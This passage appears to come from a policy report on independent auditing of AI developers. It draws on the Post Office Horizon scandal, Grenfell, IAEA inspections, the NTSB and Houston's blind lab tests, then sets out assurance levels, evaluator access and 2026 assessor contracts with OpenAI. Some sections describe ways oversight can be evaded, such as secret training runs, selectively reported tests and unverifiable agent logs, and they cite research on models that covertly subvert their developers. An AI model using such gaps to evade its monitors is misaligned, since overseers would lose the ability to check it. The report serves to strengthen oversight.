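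A cooling-off period would have delayed Sweet's move, but he would still have had the files he had copied. An inspector who has to leave a case because of job talks should also lose access to the inspection plans. The overseer can also choose its inspection targets as late as possible, so there is less to leak.

### A company that prosecuted its own branch managers

The Post Office is a company owned by the British government. Sub-postmasters run many of its branches, and they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated the sub-postmaster as responsible. Its own staff investigated, and its lawyers, or those of its former parent company, Royal Mail, decided whether to prosecute. The Post Office was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and the creditor, and often the prosecutor too. It also had a reputation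 to protect, because it had said publicly that Horizon was reliable.

Jo Hamilton's case shows how these roles affected one another. In May 2006 a Post Office investigator reported that he could find no evidence of theft. Royal Mail's lawyers charged her with theft anyway, along with 14 counts of false accounting. According to an internal memo, a theft charge "makes life so much easier" when recovering money. The prosecution later agreed not to pursue the theft charge if she pleaded guilty to false accounting, repaid the money and did not blame the computer. *First Witness Statement of Ian Rutherford Henderson* (Henderson, 2024) quotes these documents from her file.

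Around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

### How the Post Office limited Second Sight

In 2012 a group of MPs pressed the Post Office into accepting an outside review. The MPs interviewed and approved Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, but the Post Office paid the fees. Henderson, one of the firm's two main investigators, was a party to the later dispute. He wrote his 2024 statement largely from memory, with access to only 64 of his roughly 34,000 documents. His account of the Post Office's motives therefore needs some caution, but letters from the time support many of the steps he describes.

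The Post Office at first promised Second Sight unrestricted access to its documents, including confidential legal advice, and no limit on the scope of the work. Henderson had a desk in the legal department. But Second Sight also signed confidentiality agreements, which gave the Post Office grounds to threaten legal action later.

The fee influenced Second Sight before anyone threatened to stop paying it. In September 2012 a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, told Henderson that his team could connect to a branch's computer and enter keystrokes that looked exactly like the sub-postmaster's. If so, a sub-postmaster might not have made the entries that prosecutors relied on. Two senior Post Office staff firmly told Henderson he was mistaken. He told his colleague Ron Warmington that Second Sight might lose its job if he made an issue of it, and quietly kept collecting evidence. He had weighed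 the value of future work against the value of speaking up, as the economic models predict, although he used the delay to build a stronger case.

The *scope* was ambiguous because the remit of December 2012 asked whether Horizon had "systemic issues". Henderson took this to mean problems across the whole system, while Alan Bates, who led the sub-postmasters' campaign, seems to have taken it to mean problems caused by the system. In July 2013 Second Sight's interim report described two bugs that had affected 76 branches, but also stated that the firm had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office emphasised that second statement in press releases, as Henderson told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *18 June 2024* (2024) hearing.

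Second Sight bears some responsibility for this. It had advised against examining Horizon's code. It estimated that the work would take more than six months and cost over £500,000, and its investigators were not qualified to do it. It could report that it had found no system-wide fault, but it had no good evidence that none existed.

The Post Office narrowed the scope again when Second Sight began to look at criminal convictions. The Post Office had set up a mediation scheme for complaints after the interim report. Second Sight reviewed each case, and a working group chaired by Sir Anthony Hooper, a retired judge, decided which cases should go to mediation. On 21 January 2015 the Post Office wrote that analysing the evidence in an applicant's criminal case was outside both the scheme and Second Sight's remit. It also argued that accountants had no expertise in prosecutions. That was a fair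 point about Second Sight's training, although Henderson had spent four years as a part-time adviser to the official body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. The Post Office could have solved this problem by adding a criminal lawyer to the team.

Second Sight's access to documents also shrank. It saw the complete legal files in about ten cases. In two of them, the Law Gazette reported, Henderson found what he called compelling evidence that prosecutors had not disclosed material that might have helped the defence. The ten were not a random sample, so Second Sight needed the other files to learn how common the fault was, but the Post Office refused to hand them over. The Post Office also withheld the emails of its staff at Fujitsu's office and detailed records of its suspense accounts, which held unexplained balances. Between 2010 and 2015 it moved about £1.2 million from a suspense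 account into its profits. Henderson suspected that some of this belonged to sub-postmasters who had paid for losses that never happened, but he could not get a breakdown to check.

Second Sight could not ask for documents it did not know existed. Days after the interim report, Post Office lawyers received advice from Simon Clarke, a barrister, about an expert witness who had failed to mention known bugs. Neither Second Sight nor, it seems, the Post Office's own board received this advice. In its closing submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the company called the failure to inform the board "a serious failure of governance", but blamed poor procedures and a failure to see the advice's importance, not deliberate concealment.

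Confidentiality limited whom the reviewers could warn. Henderson recalls a Post Office lawyer telling him that the company would sue if he said anything that harmed it, and that he could not afford the legal fees. The Post Office also threatened to report Second Sight to the accountants' professional body for updating one of the MPs who had appointed it. In February 2015 Henderson sent his concerns to a parliamentary committee because he had learned that evidence to Parliament had some legal protection.

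On 10 March 2015, the Post Office gave Second Sight a month's notice and closed the working group. The Post Office's *Legal Letter Pack* (2015), a set of draft letters with lawyers' notes, shows that it planned to do both at once because the working group could otherwise have ordered Second Sight to do more work during the notice period. The group's independent chairman was little protection, since the Post Office could abolish the group.

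The draft letters also withdrew Second Sight's permission to discuss the scheme with James Arbuthnot, the MP who had done most to secure the review. In a note, the drafter doubted that the Post Office had the right to do this but thought it would "lose nothing" by trying. Another clause barred the two investigators from acting for anyone against the Post Office's interests for 15 months, except to finish reviews that sub-postmasters paid for with Post Office funding.

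The Post Office said it would now mediate the remaining cases, so it no longer needed the group to select them. However, the draft letters excluded applicants with criminal convictions, who had probably suffered most from any mistake. The Post Office also denied suppressing Second Sight's next report, which was due the following day, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office ends working group for IT system investigation*. The denial was partly justified, because the drafts asked Second Sight to finish the report, which came out on 9 April. In it, Second Sight concluded that Fujitsu or the Post Office had been able to change branch records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. It also wrote that missing documents had significantly restricted its work, and about 20 cases were still unfinished.

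In July 2015 the Post Office demanded that Second Sight hand over its confidential documents and destroy any copies within seven days. Henderson complied but kept a list of the documents, which he later gave to the inquiry and the police. Later investigators can use such a list to work out what to ask for, though it is much less useful than the evidence itself.

### What came after Second Sight

In January 2019, 555 sub-postmasters suing the Post Office obtained, through the court, Fujitsu's log of known errors, which Second Sight had been unable to get. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry restarts with call for a pause* reports that the log recorded thousands of bugs, hundreds of which could cause losses. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024.

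The Post Office has stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters and apologised. Victims have received over £1.2 billion, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. But other companies in England and Wales can still investigate and privately prosecute people they accuse of taking their money.

The inquiry has not yet published its conclusions about Second Sight's treatment. On 8 July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing the remaining five volumes of his report. The police are waiting for the report before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

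Henderson thinks it would have helped if Second Sight had reported directly to the Post Office's chairman and outside directors, and if contractors had the same whistleblowing protection as employees. Direct reporting might have brought his concerns to the board sooner, but directors may also want to protect the company's reputation. It would have been safer for Parliament to hold the contract and charge the Post Office for the work. The reviewers would then have needed a legal right to documents, since a company can ignore a contract it did not sign. Some AI developers have similar control over their assessors' scope and access.

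### A separation the UK chose after Grenfell

After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, the UK government had to decide whether the same body should regulate the construction industry and certify building products. The public inquiry, which finished in September 2024, recommended a single construction regulator that would also assess whether building products met the rules and issue certificates.

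The UK government agreed to create the regulator but declined to give it responsibility for testing and certification. Its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) repeats the reason, which is that this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". Inside Housing explained that the body that tested products would also decide whether testing was good enough. If the regulator had certified a dangerous cladding panel, it would have had a reason not to discover the mistake.

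The government's plan avoids one conflict of interest but leaves another, because private companies will go on testing and certifying products for the manufacturers who pay them. The Construction Index called the decision a reprieve for the Building Research Establishment and the British Board of Agrément, two certifiers that the inquiry had criticised. The inquiry's plan would have dealt with the certifiers' commercial interest, while the government's plan protects the regulator's ability to criticise them. A public testing body separate from the regulator could do both, though it would cost more and need scarce experts.

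The government instead proposed that private certifiers should need a licence from the regulator and follow a statutory code. The regulator could oversee the whole certification process and act against those who broke the rules. In Gujarat, similar certificates achieved little while nobody checked the auditors' work.

The inquiry also recommended that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history, and the government has accepted this in principle. Suppose a panel passes a fire test only 30% of the time. A manufacturer that runs the test five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, and could submit only that result unless the regulator required the failures too. An AI auditor has the same reason to ask for the results of every run of a safety test.

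None of these reforms was complete on 10 September 2026. The Building Safety Regulator, on which the government intends to build the new single regulator, had become a separate public body in January. But the government had not yet introduced legislation for the single regulator or published its response to the consultation on product reforms. It is therefore too early to know whether keeping the jobs apart will make certificates more reliable.

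### Why failures alone can mislead

Inquiries examine bodies that failed, so they leave out bodies with the same structure that did well. The table uses invented numbers to show that the same ten failures are consistent with two very different situations.

| Situation | Joined jobs: failures | Separate jobs: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Structure makes no difference | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
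| Joined jobs are much riskier | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both situations, the ten inquiry reports describe six failures by overseers with joined jobs and four by overseers without them. To tell the situations apart, a reader also needs to know how many overseers of each kind did not fail, and nobody holds inquiries into those.

The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for some of its certification work for decades before the 737 MAX, and flying became much safer during that time. This does not prove that delegation was harmless, since better engines, training and air traffic control also reduced accidents. But an assessment of delegation that counts the two MAX crashes should also count the many aircraft that the FAA certified in a similar way without such a disaster.

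Hindsight is another difficulty. Investigators who know that a rig exploded will look for faults in the agency that inspected it, and most agencies have some. If the same people examined an agency with a good safety record, they might find equally awkward conflicts of interest and think them unimportant. Hindsight affects judgements about causes more than it affects the documentary evidence. For example, the lawyer's note in the Post Office's draft letter would mean the same whatever had happened later.

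Reforms are hard to judge because they usually follow an exceptionally bad event. Such events are rare, so the next few years will probably be better even if the reform does nothing. Several things also tend to change at once. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS and Congress changed the rules on delegation, so later safe flights are weak evidence that the new rules work.

In a fairer test, researchers would choose the agencies before looking at how they turned out. They could list every national agency that both promoted and regulated a dangerous industry in 1970, and every agency that only regulated one, then compare their records over the next 50 years. They would have to adjust for how dangerous each industry is, and count near misses and suppressed warnings as well as disasters, because an agency can hide a serious fault for years without a disaster happening.

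## Inspection systems in use: how findings are checked

Inquiry reports describe how overseers failed, but other inspection systems have run for years and have records of both routine results and failures. The table shows who does what in three of them: nuclear safeguards under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), accident investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the Houston Forensic Science Center, which replaced a failed police laboratory.

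| Job | Nuclear safeguards | US accident investigation | Houston laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence | IAEA inspectors | NTSB staff, helped by company experts | The laboratory's analysts |
| Judges it | The IAEA's Board of Governors | The NTSB's board members | Judges and juries |
| Decides on consequences | The UN Security Council | Regulators and companies | Courts |
| Pays for the work | IAEA member countries | Congress | The city of Houston |

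### Nuclear inspectors who report to a board

Countries that promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material. A country can send officials along, but they may not delay the inspectors. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who must pass it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 countries. If the Board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports this to the Security Council. Members share the agency's costs on a common scale, so a country can't reward a lenient inspector with a bigger fee.

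VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. So few cases could mean that inspections deter cheating or that they miss it. Inspectors missed it in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when they visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared while it secretly worked on a bomb elsewhere. A correct finding about the declared sites could still be badly misleading. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the IAEA has to verify both the *correctness* of a country's declaration and its *completeness*, meaning that the country has left nothing out.

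In Iran's case, the weak point was what happened after the inspectors reported. They had spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites when the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025. The Board needed another resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council, and passed it only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Council. Board members vote as governments, so giving the judgment to a separate board did not make it impartial, but their votes did not change the inspectors' measurements. The Council did not have to wait for the referral to read the Director General's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which went to the Council and the Board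 at the same time.

Inspectors can also lose access because someone misuses it. After the Gulf War, a separate UN commission searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments. In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the commission's equipment to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, and now it had a good argument for keeping them out. The Security Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors worked for the UN itself, but they did not enter Iraq until late 2002.

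An AI developer could have a similar fear about an assessor who also audits its rivals or works for a government. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to specify how auditors may use what they see and what happens if they misuse it. Such rules also protect the public, because a leak would give every developer an excuse to refuse access.

### Accident investigators who cannot fine

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. The law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence. A company therefore risks less by cooperating. NTSB staff investigate, and the board's members then vote on the cause in a public meeting.

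An aircraft's manufacturer knows it best, so the NTSB makes the manufacturer a "party" to the investigation, along with the airline and sometimes the unions. The parties' experts work in groups led by NTSB staff. They help establish the facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but they do not take part in the board's analysis. Companies cannot send lawyers or insurers.

The NTSB also controls what the parties learn. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation. The NTSB responded by cutting off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering, but kept its power to demand evidence from the company. In June 2025 the board blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory staff properly, although Boeing had supplied experts to the investigation.

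The NTSB says that recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a good record for an agency that can't compel anyone, though it may partly reflect the NTSB choosing recommendations that recipients would accept. A known weakness is that the NTSB depends on the parties to its investigations. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study of those investigations, warned that companies facing large lawsuits have a reason to steer them. The NTSB is also less protected from the government than it looks, since President Trump fired one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

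### Blind samples in Houston

In 1999 a Texas jury convicted a teenager, Josiah Sutton, of rape after an analyst at the Houston police laboratory linked him to DNA from the crime. A new test excluded him in 2003, after he had spent more than four years in custody. By then, the police had stopped the laboratory's DNA work because an outside audit had found serious problems. In 2014 a separate city corporation took over the laboratory, so its analysts no longer worked for the police.

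Since 2015 the new laboratory's quality staff have mixed invented cases, for which they know the right answers, into the analysts' ordinary work. The analysts aren't told which cases are tests, so they can't take extra care with them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) reports that the quality staff had submitted 973 such samples by 2018. The analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

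However, analysts can avoid errors by calling a comparison inconclusive. *Blind Testing in Firearms* (Neuman et al., 2022) reported no wrong answers in 51 blind firearms cases, but analysts called about 40% of the comparisons with a definite right answer inconclusive. Many of those results were probably reasonable, because some of the evidence was in poor condition. Blind samples also can't reveal evidence that the police never sent to the laboratory. The laboratory is not fully independent of the city, since the police are still its main customer and the mayor appoints its board.

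An overseer could test AI auditors in the same way by adding 20 altered logs to a large set of real ones and counting how many of the 20 the auditors flag. This would be cheaper than building a model with a hidden fault, and the auditors would be less likely to recognise the test.

### Tools that protect a finding

Random, unannounced checks prevent a company from preparing only what it expects an auditor to see. Suppose a developer runs 50 versions of its models and three of them lack a required safeguard. An auditor who examines 10 chosen at random has about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. If the developer chooses the 10, the chance may be zero. Random selection also can't find the three faulty versions if the developer has left them off the list the auditor chooses from.

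Fixing methods in advance stops auditors from choosing whichever measure gives the answer they hoped for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they test. It also tells them to record each later change to the method, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance allows changes because a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. Auditors also need to follow up problems they did not expect, so it makes sense to fix the pass mark in advance without restricting the search for flaws.

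*Signed conclusions* make a specific person accountable for what an audit concludes. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Signatures may be even more useful when AI systems do much of the audit work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that AI systems could produce evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion would have to issue it.

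*Recorded dissent* makes it harder to silence part of a team. NTSB members can attach dissenting statements to their reports. If AI auditors could do the same, a developer that persuaded the lead auditor to soften a conclusion could still face written dissents from the other auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, publish them with the auditors' replies.

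*Reproducible files* let a second auditor with the same access repeat the main steps. Each file needs the exact procedures, the evidence and the reasons for important judgments, as well as the final score. Some test questions should stay out of the public version to keep developers from training on them.

When a company refuses access, an auditor can withhold reassurance or draw an *adverse inference*, which treats the refusal as evidence against the company. In November 2026, the IAEA withheld reassurance about Iran's declared nuclear material without accusing Iran of diverting it. The agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of the material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

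Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The two accounting standards they cite as precedents are milder. An accountant who can't get enough evidence usually qualifies the opinion or declines to give one.

A company's refusal to give auditors access is stronger evidence that its safety claim is false when honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose 10% of safety claims are false, and companies refuse access 60% of the time when their claims are false but 10% of the time when their claims are true, to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 40%. If honest companies also refused 60% of the time, the chance would stay at 10%. Offering a secure room and strict confidentiality gives honest companies less reason to refuse, which makes a refusal stronger evidence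 of a false claim.

### How back-checks accumulate

A low rate of back-checks can expose an auditor who distorts many findings. In Gujarat, technicians repeated a random 20% of readings. If each finding has a 20% chance of being re-tested, and a re-test always exposes distortion, an auditor who distorts one finding has a 20% chance of being caught. Distorting ten findings raises the chance of being caught at least once to about 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

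| Distorted findings | Caught, if re-tests always expose distortion | Caught, if they expose it 80% of the time | Caught, if they expose it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 83% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 97% | 33% |

The last column is closer to the case of an auditor who barely looked and truthfully reported finding nothing. The table also assumes that the re-tests succeed or fail independently, which they won't if they all use the same weak method.

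Slow re-tests weaken the deterrent. In the earlier example, softening a finding was worth $800,000 to the auditor. If re-tests always expose softened findings, and each result arrives before the next audit, an auditor who expects to lose $4 million when caught has no reason to start. If all the results arrive after ten audits, the auditor can collect $8 million before being caught, and the loss would have to be about $9 million to deter it.

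Repeated checks also make it more likely that an honest auditor will be wrongly contradicted. If each finding has a 20% chance of being re-tested, and a re-test wrongly contradicts an honest finding 5% of the time, an honest auditor has about a 10% chance of at least one false mismatch in ten findings and a 63% chance in a hundred. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a closer examination before any penalty.

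### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much of a conclusion rests on the auditor's own evidence and how much on what the company told them. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks of sending requests to one system | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
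| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and some monitoring | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any area | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of software, hardware and staff | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | Several million dollars a year |

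At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, though probably not sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Transluce's six-week agreement with OpenAI is shorter than AAL-2 requires.

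The higher levels cover the whole company, because an audit can assess a model correctly and still misjudge its developer. For example, a company might protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, partly because auditors could not establish that they had seen everything relevant. Someone could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave little trace. Auditors would need to account for the company's computing power and verify which models it had trained, but the methods for this are immature.

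Confidentiality makes completeness harder to check, because the information that would reassure outsiders is often a trade secret. Cryptographic methods might let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but they need too much computing for use at this scale. A related method lets an evaluator and a developer keep their secrets from each other, but researchers have tested it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

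The two highest levels also need continuous monitoring, because a company can change a system moments after an inspector leaves. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Part of the obstacle is organisational, since AAL-3 auditors could interview anyone relevant, while under OpenAI's November programme the company can often decide which staff the assessors speak to.

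### What evaluators get to see

An assurance level describes how far readers can rely on a conclusion. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale for evaluators' access. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query the model, including versions without refusal training, but cannot examine its internals. At AL2, they can retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words. At AL3, they can examine and change its internal workings and see full reports of the company's own tests.

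Those probabilities make rare failures easier to study. An evaluator who sends 300 requests will probably miss an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries. With AL2 access, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear. The calculation doesn't cover other wordings of the same harmful advice.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach of frontier developers. They write that no outside evaluators had piloted AL3-style model access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Too little time is a more basic problem. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues use that figure even for AL1. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Deeper access does not make up for a lack of time, because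 it usually takes longer to use.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that accepted evidence assumes and the access an independent verifier can get. For example, an evaluator with AL1 access can report that a model did not deceive anyone in the tests. A regulator who accepts this as proof that the model has no hidden tendency to deceive is relying on access the evaluator never had.

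### When a conclusion expires

A correct conclusion can go out of date within days. The developer might loosen a filter, give the model a new tool or send some requests to a different model, and any of these changes could alter the risk. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and to lapse automatically if any of these changes materially. Under that rule, a finding about GPT-6 Astra would not carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra.

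Different parts of a company need checks at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining safety culture and management once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor a model continuously for changes in behaviour.

It is hard to decide which changes to a model should invalidate an audit's findings, and the field has no agreed rule. If every small update did, auditors would spend most of their time on trivial re-tests. But small changes can add up. Ten updates that each raise the rate of harmful answers by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. Auditors should therefore compare each new version with the last one they audited, because comparing it only with the previous update would miss the gradual increase.

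### When the developer holds all the evidence

After a panel blew off a 737 MAX, Boeing could not find a record of the factory work on it. Investigators still worked out that bolts had been missing, because the recovered panel lacked the damage that bolts would have caused. A photograph that Boeing employees had sent one another also showed bolts missing. AI auditors usually have to rely on records that the developer creates, stores and can alter, because they have no physical evidence to examine.

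Signed conclusions, recorded dissent and methods fixed in advance protect a finding from a biased auditor, but not from missing evidence. Back-checks and reproducible files don't protect against missing evidence either if the second team gets the same incomplete file. The more useful tools take some of the evidence out of the developer's control.

A developer can give another organisation a digital fingerprint of each log when the log is made. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the log, and the other organisation can hold it without seeing the log. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to check discoveries claimed by AI research systems, in which an independent authority registers each run before it begins. A developer could not then submit only its best run, because the others would be on the register.

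This works only for runs that somebody registers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a claim of complete logs also needs a second record that the audited agent does not write. A cloud provider's bill could be that record. If a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, it can use up to 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared runs account for 6.5 million, the other 0.7 million might be idle time or a secret run. If the developer has no other chips, the gap limits how large a secret run could be, though it doesn't prove deception.

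Auditors can also use the public product through ordinary accounts and compare it with the version they received. They should keep these accounts secret, because the developer might treat the accounts differently if it recognised them. This comparison can't reveal anything about models used only inside the company. For those, auditors depend much more on employees who are willing to report what is missing from the records, and Brundage and colleagues suggest paying them bounties.

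An independent auditor may still rely on tools that aren't independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore grades three things: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor runs on the same underlying technology as the system it checks, and how good the evidence is. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A model that audits its own family's work gets the bottom grade for shared technology, and an agent's own account of what it did gets the bottom grade for evidence. This matters because human audit teams short of time already pass much of the analysis to AI agents.

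Auditors need to secure these records early, because later access may not recover what they missed. Inspectors have been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026). If an AI developer deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who gets access after a three-month dispute may find that the logs they needed are gone.

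A developer can refuse all of these arrangements, in which case the auditor can report only the refusal. Customers, insurers and regulators could still decline to rely on the safety claim until the auditor gets access, even without proof that the claim is false.

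## Contracts between AI developers and outside assessors in 2026

An auditor can report a developer's refusal only if its contract allows it to. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of three weeks they spent inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the summary was complete or missing its most serious findings. The contracts that assessors described in November let them disclose more, but developers kept a good deal of control over which records assessors could see, which staff they could question and what evidence they could publish.

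### Two visits to OpenAI in the summer

The monitoring exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI later told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

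METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had better terms for publication. Its report opened by stating that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among the work for which METR does not accept compensation.

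Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, according to Semafor. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three had read transcripts for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) takes about 50 hours to read. This is probably why they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the report is weaker evidence about earlier events.

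In late July, about a month before its report came out, METR published a list of questions that a thorough outside investigation of such an incident should answer, and the access it might require, according to METR's *Updates*. Readers could then compare the investigation with that list. But METR needed OpenAI's permission to get access, whereas the NTSB can demand evidence from a manufacturer after an air accident.

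### What the November agreements allow

On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI offered its four assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed, according to ITPro. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). OpenAI also said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The commentator thezvi noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

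Apollo Research got the most detailed assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it could make the company look bad. Apollo will find that promise hard to enforce because it can't inspect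 the withheld information to check OpenAI's stated reason.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI decided which run METR would examine, but choosing the largest leaves the company much less room to favour a well-behaved model than a more flexible criterion would. METR sets its own priorities within that run, subject to the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

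Transluce, which will assess OpenAI's models, published the fullest account of its terms. From early December, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable, but a company that runs its own screening can also use it to exclude assessors it expects to be difficult.

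Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The right to publish this is valuable because a developer that refuses a sensible request can expect questions about it. It also gives Transluce a reason to request everything it needs, including access it expects OpenAI to refuse, since the published list of refusals could otherwise be misleadingly short.

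Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire also has ties to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which invested in it in April 2025. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could become a possible buyer again.

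### What an employee may tell an assessor

Employees may know which test nobody repeated or which warning a manager ignored. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, according to an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

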